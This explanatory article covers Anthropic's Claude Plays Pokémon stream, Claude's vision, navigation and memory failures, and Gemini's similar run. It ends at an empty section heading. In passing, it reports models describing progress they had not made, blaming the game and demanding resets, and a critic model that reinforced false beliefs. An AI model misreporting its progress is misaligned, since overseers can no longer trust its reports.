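# David Hershey on where Claude gets stuck playing Pokémon Red

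## How Claude plays the game, and why Hershey built the stream

Claude Plays Pokémon is an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, plays *Pokémon Red*, a 1996 game for Nintendo's Game Boy handheld. David Hershey of Anthropic built it, and it has streamed live on Twitch since February 2025. The first version on the stream, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could beat some of the game's bosses but could also get badly stuck. About three days after the launch, when Hershey recorded the interview *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025) with MLOps Community, the model had been in one spot for two days and 1,500 people were still watching. A later version finished the game in 2026, after more than a year of attempts, according to the forum post *On getting unstuck*.

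Hershey has described Claude's failures at length in interviews and talks. They interest him because a model working for days without help needs many of the abilities the game requires.

### A playground for agents

Hershey works on Anthropic's Applied AI team, which helps customers build products with Claude. In 2024 some of them were building agents. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, seeing the result of each step before it chooses the next. Hershey told MLOps Community that he wanted to build agents himself and picked the most enjoyable place he could think of to do it. A colleague had already connected Claude to Pokémon as a small test, and Hershey took up the idea in June 2024.

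He also wanted to see how Claude copes when it has to "work over a very long period of time", as he put it in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*. Researchers call a job that takes many hours and thousands of dependent steps a long-horizon task. Hershey told MLOps Community why customers care about such tasks. If an agent makes one small mistake near the end of a job, its user has to go back over the whole job to find it, and may as well have done the work alone.

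Hershey first tried some published systems, including Voyager, a 2023 project in which Nvidia researchers had a language model play *Minecraft*. Latent Space's *How Claude 3.7 Plays Pokémon* describes Voyager as more about the agent framework than the quality of the model. Hershey preferred to write his own software, partly because he learns by building things and partly because he wanted to get to know the model. He said people can learn a lot about how Claude thinks by reading large amounts of its output. He posted clips to an internal Slack channel, joking that he was Claude's social media manager, and for months only his colleagues saw the results.

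### What the game asks of a player

The player controls a boy, seen from above, who leaves his house in Pallet Town and receives his first Pokémon, a fighting creature, from Professor Oak. He then walks from town to town through forests and caves. The player can fight, catch or run from the wild Pokémon that appear on the way. A team holds up to six Pokémon, each with at most four moves, and every move has a type that is strong against some opponents and weak against others. Eight towns have a gym, and the player earns a badge by beating its leader. After the eighth badge, the player faces four strong trainers and a champion, and beating them ends the story.

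Battles are only part of the difficulty. The player often has to run an errand elsewhere before moving on. An old man blocks a road until the player has delivered a parcel, and small trees block paths until a Pokémon has learned to cut them down. But there is no penalty for thinking slowly. If the whole team faints, which players call a blackout, the player returns to a Pokémon Center, the game's hospital, with less money but the same badges and items.

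### One turn of play

The game runs in an emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy on an ordinary computer. When Hershey restarted the stream in front of an audience in May 2025, in his talk *Claude plays Pokemon* (2025), the computer was in his basement in Seattle. Around the model sits a harness, the software that gives it screenshots, tools, instructions and memory. One turn of the model counts as one action, and it goes roughly like this:

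1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains brief instructions, descriptions of the tools, Claude's own notes and the recent history of play.
2. The prompt includes the latest screenshot and a few facts that the harness reads directly from the game's memory, such as the player's location.
3. Claude writes out its reasoning, often a paragraph or more.
4. Claude calls a tool, for instance to press the A button.
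5. The harness carries out the command, takes a new screenshot and sends it back, and the next action begins.

Hershey's *Claude Plays Pokemon – Starter Version*, a stripped-down copy of the program that he released for others to try, runs on the same loop. In the talk, he gave the example of Claude planning to speak to the player character's mother and pressing A. The next screenshot shows a dialogue box, so Claude can tell that the press worked and carry on.

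Claude has three tools. One presses the Game Boy's buttons, and another edits the knowledge base, the notes Claude keeps for itself. With the third, the Navigator, Claude names a visible spot on the screen and the harness walks the player's character there if he can reach it. Hershey added the Navigator because Claude reads the screen poorly. His instructions tell Claude this, and tell it to use the Navigator for walking, which it does badly, and to press buttons directly in battles, which it handles well enough. He told MLOps Community that this was the only real simplification he made. The facts from the game's memory are arguably another, since Engadget reported that he supplied them to limit the confusion when Claude misreads an image.

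Claude can also queue several button presses in one action, but it receives no picture until the last press has gone through. Claude might plan to press A repeatedly and stop when a conversation ends, but it cannot stop partway, and the extra presses start the conversation again. Hershey said in the talk that this happened "all the time". He once saw queued presses overwrite one of a Pokémon's existing moves while it was learning a new one, which did real damage to that attempt. To remedy this, he stated the limitation in the instructions.

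Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also handicapped because it called only one tool at a time, so writing down where it had met the boy's mother took an extra action. Hershey restarted the stream with the Claude 4 models, which could press a button and update the notes in the same turn.

### Thirty actions, then a summary

During the MLOps Community interview, Hershey read from the stream that Claude had taken 16,884 actions in about three days. That is about one every fifteen seconds, each with its own reasoning and roughly one screenshot. This is too much to fit in Claude's context window, the limited amount of text and images the model can take in at once. Anything outside the window has no effect on what Claude does next. The harness has to discard old material, so there must be some way of choosing what to keep.

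Hershey leaves most of that decision to Claude. After every 30 actions, Claude summarises what it has done, and the summary replaces the full record. At that rate, three days of play would produce about 560 summaries. Claude could use something it learned on the first morning on the third day only if every summary in between kept it. Claude could try to carry everything forward, but Hershey pointed out that the summary then bloats.

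The knowledge base is for facts that Claude needs to keep long term. Claude adds, rewrites and deletes sections, and the harness puts the current text back into the prompt on later turns. Hershey's example of a possible entry was that electric attacks work well against water Pokémon. Because Claude controls the contents, mistaken notes go back into the prompt along with correct ones. Hershey said he was not sure he had found the best way to manage memory.

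### From the first house to the third badge

Hershey went back to the project whenever Anthropic released a significant new model. He told The Information that the oldest model in the comparison, Claude 3.0 Sonnet, could not get the game going at all. *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic's post introducing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reports that the old model never left the house where the story begins.

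Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed, one in June 2024 and an improved one in October, which people often call 3.6. Hershey's accounts of them differ slightly. He told MLOps Community that the June version got out of the house and wandered around, and that the October version went a little further and got its first Pokémon. According to Summify's *Claude Plays Pokémon Hackathon*, a machine-written summary of another of his talks, the June version barely managed to choose its first Pokémon and the October version reached Viridian City, the next town. The summary may be garbled, or Hershey may have had different attempts in mind. In both accounts, the 3.5 models were still at the very beginning of the game. Hershey considered streaming the October version publicly, but he thought the show would have been over in about twelve hours.

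Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a large step up. Anthropic reported that it beat three gym leaders and won their badges, but it played very slowly. A viewer's forum post, *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, noted that the third badge comes after some 35,000 actions on Anthropic's chart. The post put that at perhaps 140 hours of play, while an average person finishes the entire game in 26. The post's estimated pace of 10,000 actions in 40 hours fits well with the count Hershey read out.

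Hershey said the new model did better because it "spends less time stuck on assumptions". He told Engadget that it would still make a wrong guess and act on it for hours, but that earlier models would have kept acting on it more or less forever.

It is hard to say how much of the progress came from the models alone, because the harness changed too. Hershey tried several designs in 2024, and he built the Navigator only after watching Claude walk around badly. Anthropic did not state whether the older models in its chart had the same tools. Some of Hershey's remarks suggest, though, that his engineering was not the main cause. His most common change for a new model was to delete instructions, the "band aids" he had written to stop its predecessors from making stupid mistakes, and the play got better when he did.

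### No route and no training on the game

Hershey could have programmed a route for Claude to follow to the end of the game. He told Engadget that this would only have tested whether Claude can carry out a rigid set of instructions, and everyone at Anthropic already knew it could. He wanted to see what Claude does when it has to work out the next step for itself.

For the same reason, Hershey did not want Anthropic to train Claude on *Pokémon Red*. Some specialised game-playing systems learn from the equivalent of hundreds of years of play, but Claude had no such practice. Hershey told MLOps Community that he intended to keep it that way, because the fun was in seeing how the model handles an environment nobody has prepared it for.

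Claude was "not trained on Pokémon" in the sense that it lacked experience of acting on what it knew about the game. It already knew some basic facts, including the names of the gym leaders and the order in which a player must beat them. BGR's *Claude AI Playing Pokemon Red Might Be Your Next Twitch Obsession* quoted the stream's description of Claude as playing "entirely on its own". That phrase seems to describe Claude's decisions fairly but to overstate somewhat how independently it walked around.

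### Badges as a measure of long work

The usual tests of language models are sets of questions. MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and GPQA consists of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Hershey complained to MLOps Community that most such tests mark a model's response to a prompt as right or wrong, and that very few check whether a model can take in new information, try something else and make progress. Dianne Na Penn, who leads research for Anthropic's product team, similarly told The Information that an SAT score does not show how smart a person is.

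Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a good example of the gap. It had stayed in one spot in Pokémon Red for two days, but Anthropic reported a GPQA score of 84.8% for it when a scoring model picked the best of 256 attempts at each question.

Tests of longer work are scarce because the work is hard to grade. If a model spends ten hours on a project, somebody has to judge how good the work was. A game is easier to grade because the model has either beaten the gym leader or it hasn't, and getting that far takes hours of coherent play. Anthropic came to use the badges internally to measure how long a model stays coherent. Hershey was still making the case for the game in early 2026, when he told the Wall Street Journal that it lets Anthropic evaluate a model "in a quantitative way". iPhone in Canada's *Why Your Childhood Pokémon Games Are the Newest Test for Advanced AI* (2026) repeated the remark. 3DTested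 carried another of his comments to the newspaper, that Pokémon is "a lot less constrained than Pong", one of the simple games on which researchers had tested earlier systems.

The game also revealed differences between models that the question tests missed. Hershey told MLOps Community that some benchmark scores looked similar from one model to the next, but the contrast in Pokémon was "night and day". He thought that lacking one small skill often keeps a model from completing a whole task. For example, a model that learns to click on the right cell of a spreadsheet can suddenly fill in spreadsheets, even though it seems hardly any smarter in conversation.

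The same reasoning counts against badges as a measure of general ability, as Hershey conceded to Engadget. Claude might have lacked only a "tiny set of skills" needed to finish the game, so a later model could finish it without being much better at long tasks in general. Badges are also a coarse measure. Two models might both stop at the second badge, one because it cannot find its way out of a cave and the other because it has lost track of where it was going. Only someone who reads the reasoning and watches the screen can tell which problem each model had.

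## Misreading the screen and getting lost in mazes

Hershey's first explanation for Claude's slow progress, he told MLOps Community, was that it was still not very good at seeing the screen. Engadget also named vision as one of the main reasons Claude struggled. Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, thinks interpreting the screen is the first problem any language model faces in a game. He described it in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* as the question "What do these pixels mean?"

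Claude misreads the screen in several ways. It may mistake one object for another, misjudge where the character stands in relation to an object, or fail to notice that a button press did nothing. Hershey's main remedy, the Navigator, deals mostly with misjudged positions.

### Taking one thing for another

*Pokémon Red* is drawn in small squares, with only one or two for a staircase or doormat. People can recognize objects from a few pixels, but Engadget reported that AI systems in general find pixel art hard. Summify's *How Claude Plays Pokémon was made*, a machine-written summary of Hershey's interview with Latent Space, says Claude had trouble telling doors from text boxes, the panels that display the game's dialogue.

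*Research Notes*, an anonymous forum post from spring 2025, provides the most detailed outside evidence. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 with a modified copy of Hershey's starter program. The game begins in a bedroom with stairs in one corner. The models usually walked straight to the bed or a plant, identified it as the stairs, and spent 50 to 70 actions searching before they found the real ones by chance. Only o3 ever went directly to the stairs, on one of several tries. Outdoors, the models mistook open ground for buildings and walked back and forth looking for the door. When Claude had to draw a map of Viridian Forest while standing in tall grass, it drew almost nothing but trees.

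The models made these mistakes even though the author had coloured the screenshots as Hershey does on the stream, with red for squares the character cannot enter and cyan for the rest. They still sometimes tried to walk through red squares. Without the colours, they did worse and spent a lot of time trying to walk through walls.

A single misreading could hold up a whole run. The author blamed poor vision for the failure of the run being streamed at the time. The way forward lay behind a small tree that a Pokémon could cut down, and Claude could not tell that tree from the ordinary ones around it.

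People misread these pictures too. A commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* remembered being unable to leave the first room at eight or nine, because the exit is a carpet that the player has to stand on before pressing down. Others mistook the exit of Viridian Forest for a wall. So the game is partly to blame, but a child who works out what the carpet is will probably recognise the next one. Claude can only write the discovery in its notes, and it then still has to match that description to the pixels.

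### Judging where the character stands

The game always draws the player's character in the middle of the screen, so a door three squares right of the middle and two up is that far from the character. To reach it, Claude has to locate the character and the door, work out how far apart they are in each direction, and check the squares along the way for anything it has to go around.

Hershey told MLOps Community that Claude did not understand well the difference between where it is and where it wants to go. According to Summify, he tried a lot of prompting but still could not get across an idea like "the middle of the screen", a serious problem because the player's character is always there. In *Research Notes*, all three models were very bad at following any route more complicated than a straight line, even with labelled squares and an explanation of how coordinates work.

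An error of one square can keep Claude from getting through a door. Claude may identify the door correctly but stop one square to the left of it and press up, so the character walks into the wall.

### Presses that do nothing

Someone holding the Game Boy would notice this at once, because the character stops moving and the game makes a bumping sound. Engadget pointed out that Claude can't see movement or hear sound. It gets a still picture after the button press and has to compare it with the previous one to discover that nothing has changed. The comparison doesn't help much if Claude was already unsure where the character was standing.

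Claude may also assume a button press worked. Summify lists imagined successes among Claude's common errors. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, written by a viewer, describes Claude trying to talk to trainers it had already beaten. It often failed even to start the conversation and did not understand why its inputs had no effect.

A wasted press uses one action, or about fifteen seconds. A wrong explanation wastes more time. If Claude decides that the door must be further along the wall, it will try the next square, and then the one after that. *Research Notes* describes models that approached a building from every side for a long time, then suddenly reported the door's correct position and walked in.

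### The Navigator

The harness prints coordinates over the screenshot, and Claude gives the Navigator the coordinates of its destination. The Navigator finds a path across walkable squares and moves the character there. Claude doesn't need to locate the character, count squares or plan a way around a table. Summify's summary of Hershey's hackathon talk describes this as a "touchscreen" for Claude and credits it with making movement much faster.

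Claude still has to pick the right square. If it mistakes the bed for the stairs, the Navigator will walk the character to the bed. The tool also works only within the visible screen, which is ten squares wide and nine high. To cross a cave, Claude has to choose a spot near the edge, look at the new screen and choose again. A tool that could reach any point in the cave would have found the way out by itself, which would have been close to the programmed route Hershey had rejected.

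*Research Notes* rates the Navigator less highly. Claude hardly used the tool, and at first used it badly because it couldn't tell which square was which until coordinates were added to the screenshots. The stream already had those coordinates, and its instructions told Claude to walk with the Navigator, which may explain why Hershey saw a bigger benefit. *Research Notes* also says the tool hid much of Claude's weakness at finding its way.

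### Facts from the game's memory

Hershey told MLOps Community that the facts the harness reads from the game's memory, such as Claude's location, were fairly minor, but the outside tests suggest they matter a good deal. When the models in *Research Notes* weren't given the name of their current location, they freely invented one and acted on it. Even when given the name, they often argued that it must be wrong. The author had to warn them sternly that it came straight from the game's memory and that they must trust it.

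The location name corrects a mistake about which town or cave Claude is in, but it doesn't show which passage leads out. Claude Fable 5, a much later model, finished the game from the pictures alone, without maps, navigation aids or extra game data, according to the blog post *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*.

### Mt. Moon

Mt. Moon is a cave between the first and second gyms, with three floors connected by ladders. The player enters on the top floor, goes down to the bottom and comes up near the exit on the far side. Several ladders lead down from the entrance floor, but most end in closed-off passages. Each floor is larger than the screen, so Claude never sees the whole layout.

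According to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, Claude kept taking a route that led nowhere because it was closer than the correct one. It also went in loops and inched along solid walls, looking for exits that could not be there.

A simple example shows why this does so much harm. Suppose three ladders lead down and only one is right. A player who remembers each failure needs two tries on average and never more than three. One who forgets every failure and chooses at random needs three on average. But a player who forgets and always takes the nearest ladder will never get out if the nearest one is wrong. The post's author similarly suspected that Claude would have done better if it had explored more at random and relied less on careful but short-sighted reasoning.

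Claude could write down which ladders it had tried, but because it sees the screen poorly, its notes about dead ends may identify the wrong ladder. In *Research Notes*, Claude and the other models could attach permanent labels to places on the map. Wrong labels were rare, but one could distract a model for hundreds of actions.

The same author tried marking every square Claude had already visited. This helped only slightly until Claude was instructed to do a "depth-first search", a standard programming method which means following one path to its end, then going back to the last untried branch and following that. Claude made a credible attempt at this in Viridian Forest but lost confidence just short of the exit. It apparently knew the method but could not stick to it long enough.

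Reports of how long Claude spent in Mt. Moon differ because they describe different times and runs. In late February 2025, during the stream's first week, The Information reported that Claude had been there for at least a day. By 4 March, Latent Space had added a note to its episode description that Claude had escaped. The viewer's post, from later that month, gives 78 hours for run 2. At that time, run 3 had been in the cave for 24 hours, and an hour later a blackout sent Claude back to a point before the entrance.

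*Research Notes* gives another figure, 69 hours, which is probably from run 3, in which Claude wrongly believed it had already got through the cave. The post describes Claude searching a blank rock wall for a way to Vermilion City that avoided Mt. Moon. Later in the spring, Claude was back in the cave and used a Pokémon's digging move to return to the start more than a hundred times.

At the pace the viewer estimated, 78 hours is about 19,500 actions, more than half of run 2's 35,000. A Mashable article that CCStartup reposted cites Reddit users who thought a child would need a few hours. That is a guess, but even a very slow child would be far ahead of Claude.

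### The Safari Zone

The player can wander Mt. Moon indefinitely, but the Safari Zone, a park in Fuchsia City much later in the game, ends each visit after a fixed number of steps. The player has to cross it to collect items needed for the rest of the game, so walking in circles can use up the steps before the player reaches them.

Hershey told The Information that he expected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to struggle badly there even if it got out of Mt. Moon. He said Mt. Moon had shown that "optimal pathing is not what we're good at yet". The model may never have got far enough to test his forecast. According to Summify, it reached Celadon City, which usually comes before Fuchsia.

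### Similar errors in a newer game

Models still had trouble with walls in 2026. *PokeGym* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 tasks in *Pokémon Legends: Z-A*, a recent 3D game with a movable camera. The models saw only pictures and received no data from the game's memory. The researchers counted how often a model tried to move but the character stayed in place. Models that did this more often tended to complete fewer tasks, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.65. Hard tasks could cause both the collisions and the failures, so the correlation does not show whether one caused the other.

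The researchers therefore intervened whenever OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had made three such moves in a row. Telling the model it was stuck lowered its average success rate from 58.7% to 43.3%. Making the character take three steps back raised it to 62.2%, although the rate on tasks that mixed several skills fell slightly. GPT-5.2 often detected it was stuck but still chose moves that did not free it. Some weaker models continued as though the path were clear, which is closer to the imagined successes Hershey described.

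Showing GPT-5.2 the picture from before its last action along with the current one raised its success on mixed tasks from 33% to 73%. On navigation tasks, the rate rose only from 30% to 35%. An earlier picture makes it easier to see whether a move worked, but it doesn't show which way to go next.

All the models also sometimes saw their target but could not reach it, much as Claude can recognise a door and miss it by a square. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed a navigation task, 6.8% of its attempts to move had no effect, compared with 6.3% when it succeeded. This difference is small, so collisions probably did not cause most of its navigation failures.

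## Loops, false beliefs and odd strategies

Claude usually loses a few minutes when it misreads a door. Most of the delays that lasted days came from mistakes it had written in its notes, because Claude keeps its notes longer than the screenshots that would have proved them wrong.

### From a guess to a loop

A blog post with the same title as Hershey's talk, *Claude plays Pokemon*, reproduces some of Claude's notes from the early stream. Claude had written that it was standing at the entrance of the Pokémon Center in Cerulean City, the town after Mt. Moon. It gave the building's coordinates and planned to go in and heal its team. In fact it was standing in front of an ordinary house. This mistake lasted only a few steps, until Claude tried to go in and nothing happened. One that lasts longer goes roughly like this:

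1. Claude makes a guess, often from a misread screenshot.
2. It writes the guess in its knowledge base as a fact. The note on the Pokémon Center included the colour of the roof but no hint of doubt.
3. Within about eight minutes, a summary replaces the screenshot behind the guess. Only the summary and the notes remain, and Claude wrote both.
4. Claude reads the note again on later turns. It can no longer check the note against the original picture, and its instructions tell it to rely on the knowledge base and distrust what it already knows about the game.
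5. Claude acts on the note. When the action fails, Claude looks for an explanation that lets it keep the belief, and may write that down too.

The last step makes a loop persist. *Research Notes* lists an example from the stream. The way south out of Cerulean City runs through a burgled house with an exit at the back. Claude marked the house as "explored" without having seen the back half, then failed to find the way out for days. With the house marked as explored, Claude had no reason to go back inside, and nothing it saw elsewhere in the city could show that the note was wrong.

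Notes also affect where Claude goes. A viewer commenting on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* noticed that Claude preferred places that appeared often in its notes, and that every visit added more mentions. In Mt. Moon, Claude once reached a ladder it rarely found, then ran back to one it had seen hundreds of times to check where that led. Even correct notes didn't always help. Claude recorded that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed" there was no way through an eastern wall, but tried again whenever it saw the wall. The commenter thought this was partly because Claude was too good-tempered to get impatient and stop.

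Claude can lose a solution much as it loses evidence. *Research Notes* points out that models have no real sense of how long a puzzle took them, so they don't know which answers are worth writing down. In *An AI's mission to 'teach' itself Pokemon Red*, GamesRadar writer van der Velde described Claude getting through the burgled house after dozens of hours in Cerulean City. It then jumped down a ledge that put it back in the city, to talk to someone outside the gym it had almost certainly spoken to before.

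*Research Notes* offers some indirect support for Hershey's view that Claude 3.7 Sonnet drops false assumptions sooner than earlier models did, though it compares Claude with rival models rather than older versions of Claude. It reports that Claude was noticeably better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 at occasionally announcing that its earlier statements were nonsense. o3 once spent 800 actions wrongly believing that a building was a Pokémon Center, which cost about $100. o3 was better at remembering what was in its context window, but in this case that included its own mistakes. Hershey's estimate of hours per false assumption looks too low for the worst loops on the stream, which lasted days.

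### Run 2 and the way out of Cerulean City

*So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* describes the first run as little more than a test. In run 2, Claude got through Mt. Moon and then became stuck for good. To go south from Cerulean City, a player must first visit Bill, a Pokémon researcher who lives to the north. Until then, a policeman blocks the door of a burgled house. Claude never worked out that it needed to talk to Bill. It walked in circles, kept entering the same buildings and complained that the game might be broken. The run, which Engadget described as one of Claude's more promising attempts, ended at about 35,000 actions.

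A commenter on the post described what seems to be the same run. By the end, Claude's notes about how far it had got and how to get further were almost entirely false, and Claude was obsessed with searching the southern wall of Cerulean City. The commenter called this run 1 and called the next run, in which Claude kept making its own team faint, the second, but the post counts that next run as the third.

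The timings suggest that only the numbering differs. *The Blackout Strategy*, Mills's account of the stream as a viewer, gives a little over three days in Mt. Moon for the earlier run, which matches the 78 hours the post gives for run 2. The stories also fit together, because a player who hasn't visited Bill will find no way south, however carefully they search. But the post says run 2 reached Vermilion City, which is harder to explain because the city lies beyond the policeman.

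Claude could test squares along a wall for days without learning that it first had to finish an errand involving Bill. Each time it found a solid square, the gap could still be at the next one. The person running the stream told viewers that some runs were just "cursed" and held a poll on whether to reset the game.

Before run 3, Claude got a new memory system, with separate text files for short-term and long-term notes that it could edit, store and archive. A friend of the post's author, who watched the stream a lot, thought this improved navigation. But it also let Claude throw away everything it had learned about a cave.

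### Run 3 and the blackout strategy

Engadget reported that in run 3 Claude intentionally made all its Pokémon faint to escape from Mt. Moon. It then reappeared at a nearby Pokémon Center, wrongly concluded that it had crossed the cave and deleted its notes on the cave. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* agrees about the notes but attributes the fainting to a lost battle.

Mills's account explains the difference, because there were many blackouts. In Mills's version, events went in this order:

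1. Claude got fairly deep into the cave and lost its whole team in the ordinary way.
2. It woke at the Pokémon Center near the entrance, but decided that it was now on the far side. It added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of achievements.
3. It looked for the road to Cerulean City, which it thought must be close by, and wandered back into the cave.
4. Since it believed it had already crossed the cave, it concluded that it had gone backwards and needed to get out. It let its team faint on purpose.
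5. It woke at the same Pokémon Center, took this as a success and started looking for the road again.

Claude did this at least eight times in a row. It kept a file called "mt_moon_blackout_strategy" and favored it over all its other files. Mills quotes Claude reasoning that "my best option now would be to deliberately lose a battle".

So the later blackouts were clearly deliberate, while the first was probably an ordinary defeat. Both viewers' accounts describe it that way, and the false belief that made blackouts look useful came later. Engadget seems to have combined the first blackout with the later ones, and it presented the tactic as one of Claude's more novel solutions. The tactic did get Claude out of Mt. Moon, but on the side where it had entered. According to the commenter who described the obsession with the southern wall, Claude was sometimes making good progress towards the real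 exit when it gave up and blacked out.

Some people saw Claude's willingness to sacrifice its team as an ominous sign of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. Mills found it funny but not ominous. Claude was still trying to reach Cerulean City, and if it had crossed the cave, losing on purpose would have been a reasonable shortcut back.

As a safeguard, a second model, which viewers called the critic, checked Claude's notes for contradictions and outdated information after each summary. In run 3 it strongly supported the false belief. This is not very surprising, since a critic that relies on Claude's own account of events may have little evidence against it. *Research Notes* reports that a similar critic added to the test program occasionally picked up a false belief from the main model and passed it on, although it helped more often than it hurt.

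The critic eventually helped on the stream too. The same commenter had put Claude's chances of questioning the belief at "basically zero", but later reported that the critic had recognised the loop and that Claude had then crossed the cave. By then, about 44 hours had passed since the lost battle. Despite the blackouts, Claude got through the cave faster than in run 2. Mills concluded that the new memory system had helped a little overall but had also created an unexpected problem.

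*A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon*, a forum post from May 2026, reports that the critic is no longer in the harness. Nobody appears to have tested the older models without the critic, so it is hard to say how many loops it prevented.

### Half-remembered facts about the game

Knowing that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City made it easier for Claude to keep believing it had crossed Mt. Moon. Claude missed that the name covers the roads on both sides of the cave. It worked out a path that avoided the cave, going from Route 4 to Route 3, back to a northern part of Route 4 and on to Cerulean City. Claude called this path verified, but it doesn't exist.

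The facts that the harness read from the game's memory couldn't easily correct this, because they would correctly give the location as Route 4 on either side of the cave. Claude would have had to notice from the coordinates that it was at the wrong end.

Hershey was unsure whether Claude's knowledge of the game helped it. According to Summify's summary of his Latent Space interview, this knowledge sometimes led to confident hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact. This is why the instructions tell Claude to trust its notes over its memory of the game. But the notes can also be wrong, and Claude may then ignore something it knows about the game.

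*Research Notes* reports this in all three models it tested. The models had learned that the player first meets Professor Oak in the grass north of Pallet Town, but they often mistook his assistant in the laboratory for Oak and spent hundreds of actions trying to advance the story. The author concluded that the models couldn't give their own knowledge more weight than whatever text was in front of them.

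Text from the game can mislead Claude too. To board the S.S. Anne, a ship, the player has to walk down the screen. Claude had been told to go "up the gangplank", took that as a direction on the screen, and wrote a note to press up near the ship. Following the note kept it from boarding.

### Blaming the game

Older models also blamed failures on bugs in the game. In his May 2025 talk, *Claude plays Pokemon*, Hershey gave the example of the screen where the player types a name. The letters are in a grid, and pressing left at the left edge moves the cursor to the right edge. When this happened, older models decided that "The game must be bugged." Claude Opus 4 was puzzled too, but it went back through the letters the cursor had been on and worked out that the cursor had wrapped around. Hershey attributed this to the new models' ability to think at length between tool calls, which lets them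 question an assumption before acting on it again.

Older versions of Claude would often declare the game bugged when they got stuck and ask for a reset, according to Summify's summary of Hershey's hackathon talk. This belief is especially unhelpful because it can explain almost any result. If a door won't open or a character won't talk, Claude can take that as more evidence of a bug and has less reason to ask what it did wrong.

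They also sometimes role-played progress, describing advances they hadn't made. This could do lasting harm, because a summary of an imagined victory looks much like a summary of a real one.

According to the same summary, newer models had largely stopped asking for resets and kept trying. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet complained in run 2 that the game might be broken, and one viewer remembered the model on the stream writing a letter to Anthropic's staff to demand a reset.

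Persistence is an improvement if the model keeps trying different things. According to the hackathon summary, Claude also pressed A for hours at what it thought was a dialogue box. When the model asks for a reset, it has at least noticed that it is stuck. In the blackout loop, Claude was just as stuck but thought its plan was working.

### Gemini and the missing tea

Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar problems. In March 2025 an independent developer, Joel Zhang, began streaming it playing *Pokémon Blue*, a nearly identical version of the game. Google described the results in July. At one point, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he wants tea instead. Gemini remembered the tea, which doesn't exist in the original, and spent many hours trying to find it or give it to the guard.

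Google calls the underlying problem context poisoning. Gemini's harness kept a list of goals as well as summaries of past play, and false information could get into both. Correcting it in one place might leave it in the other, so removing it could take a very long time. A second copy of Gemini reviewed the play every 25 turns, but it sometimes reinforced a false goal, much as Claude's critic did. Gemini also came up with its own version of the blackout strategy, and tried walking in and out of a house to get a guard to move.

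Zhang told Gemini to play its second run as a complete newcomer and disregard what it remembered about the game, which is close to Hershey's instruction to Claude. Zhang's instruction seemed to prevent several mistakes carried over from other Pokémon games, but it may also have kept Gemini from using correct knowledge at a few important points.

Gemini still finished the game, after 813 hours in the first run and 406.5 in the second. Its harness probably helped. Using data from the game's memory, the harness automatically recorded every square Gemini explored and counted the visits. Gemini could still misunderstand this map, but it couldn't delete it or mark an unexplored room as explored. Zhang also changed the harness during the first run when Gemini had trouble, so that run doesn't show how well the model would have recovered without help.

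Gemini could be resourceful when it recognised that it was stuck. On a sloping road that pushes the player south, it got stuck on a square because the harness pressed buttons too slowly. It tried walking, digging and an escape item, and after four hours it thought of having a Pokémon fly it to another town. After each failed attempt, Gemini could tell that it was still stuck because the character hadn't moved. Claude's blackouts gave it no such signal, because each one took it back to the Pokémon Center as it expected.

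## What Hershey concluded, and how it has held up

Despite the loops, Hershey was pleased with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He thought it was better than older versions at dropping a plan that wasn't working, which matters a lot to people who build agents. In Inc.'s *Anthropic's Newest AI Wants to Be a Pokémon Master* (2025), he said customers had often complained to him that older versions had trouble abandoning a wrong guess. He credited the improvement to extended thinking, a feature that lets the model reason at length before it acts.

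Hershey was comparing 3.7 Sonnet with older models, not with people. When he spoke to Inc., the model had been in Mt. Moon for more than 27 hours. The cause of the improvement is less certain than the improvement itself, because 3.7 Sonnet was a new model that also had a new feature, and its progress in the game doesn't show which of the two helped.

### Small skills and the cost of checking

Hershey's example of a model that can suddenly fill in a spreadsheet once it learns to click the right cell was part of his broader view of how agents become useful. He told MLOps Community that an agent can look almost ready but keep failing at something minor. Then a new model has the missing skill, and the product takes off within a month or so. He thought this had happened to programming in late 2024, with the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He guessed that legal work, accounting and spreadsheets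 might follow, but said that even the labs can't reliably predict which model will make a particular agent work.

The change can be sudden because an agent saves little time while its user still has to check everything it does. Hershey put the turning point at the stage when, more often than not, the user no longer has to check the agent's work.

A slight gain in reliability at each step could be enough for a model to finish a long task. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a single mistake spoils it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish in about 37% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish in about 90%. Someone chatting with the two models might hardly notice a difference. Pokémon is more forgiving, since Claude can recover from most mistakes, but it still has to get past some obstacles to finish the game.

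A viewer quoted in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* was more optimistic about agents that need help. He thought hourly guidance from a person would have got Claude perhaps ten times further, and that one employee might look after ten such agents. This is plausible for a game, where a glance at the screen shows that Claude is still in the same cave. It would work less well for a legal analysis, which is closer to what Hershey had in mind, because a mistake on the second page is harder to spot.

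### Two forecasts

Hershey told The Information that he suspected 3.7 Sonnet wouldn't finish the game, and he was right. He was less sure about its successors. He told Engadget that a slightly better model might win and make the test uninteresting, or the next models might improve for reasons he didn't yet understand, in which case he could still learn from the game.

The Information also asked whether finishing the game would mean the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Hershey said it would "definitely make me question some things". That is in some tension with his view that a few small skills might be enough to win.

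### The dispute over executive function

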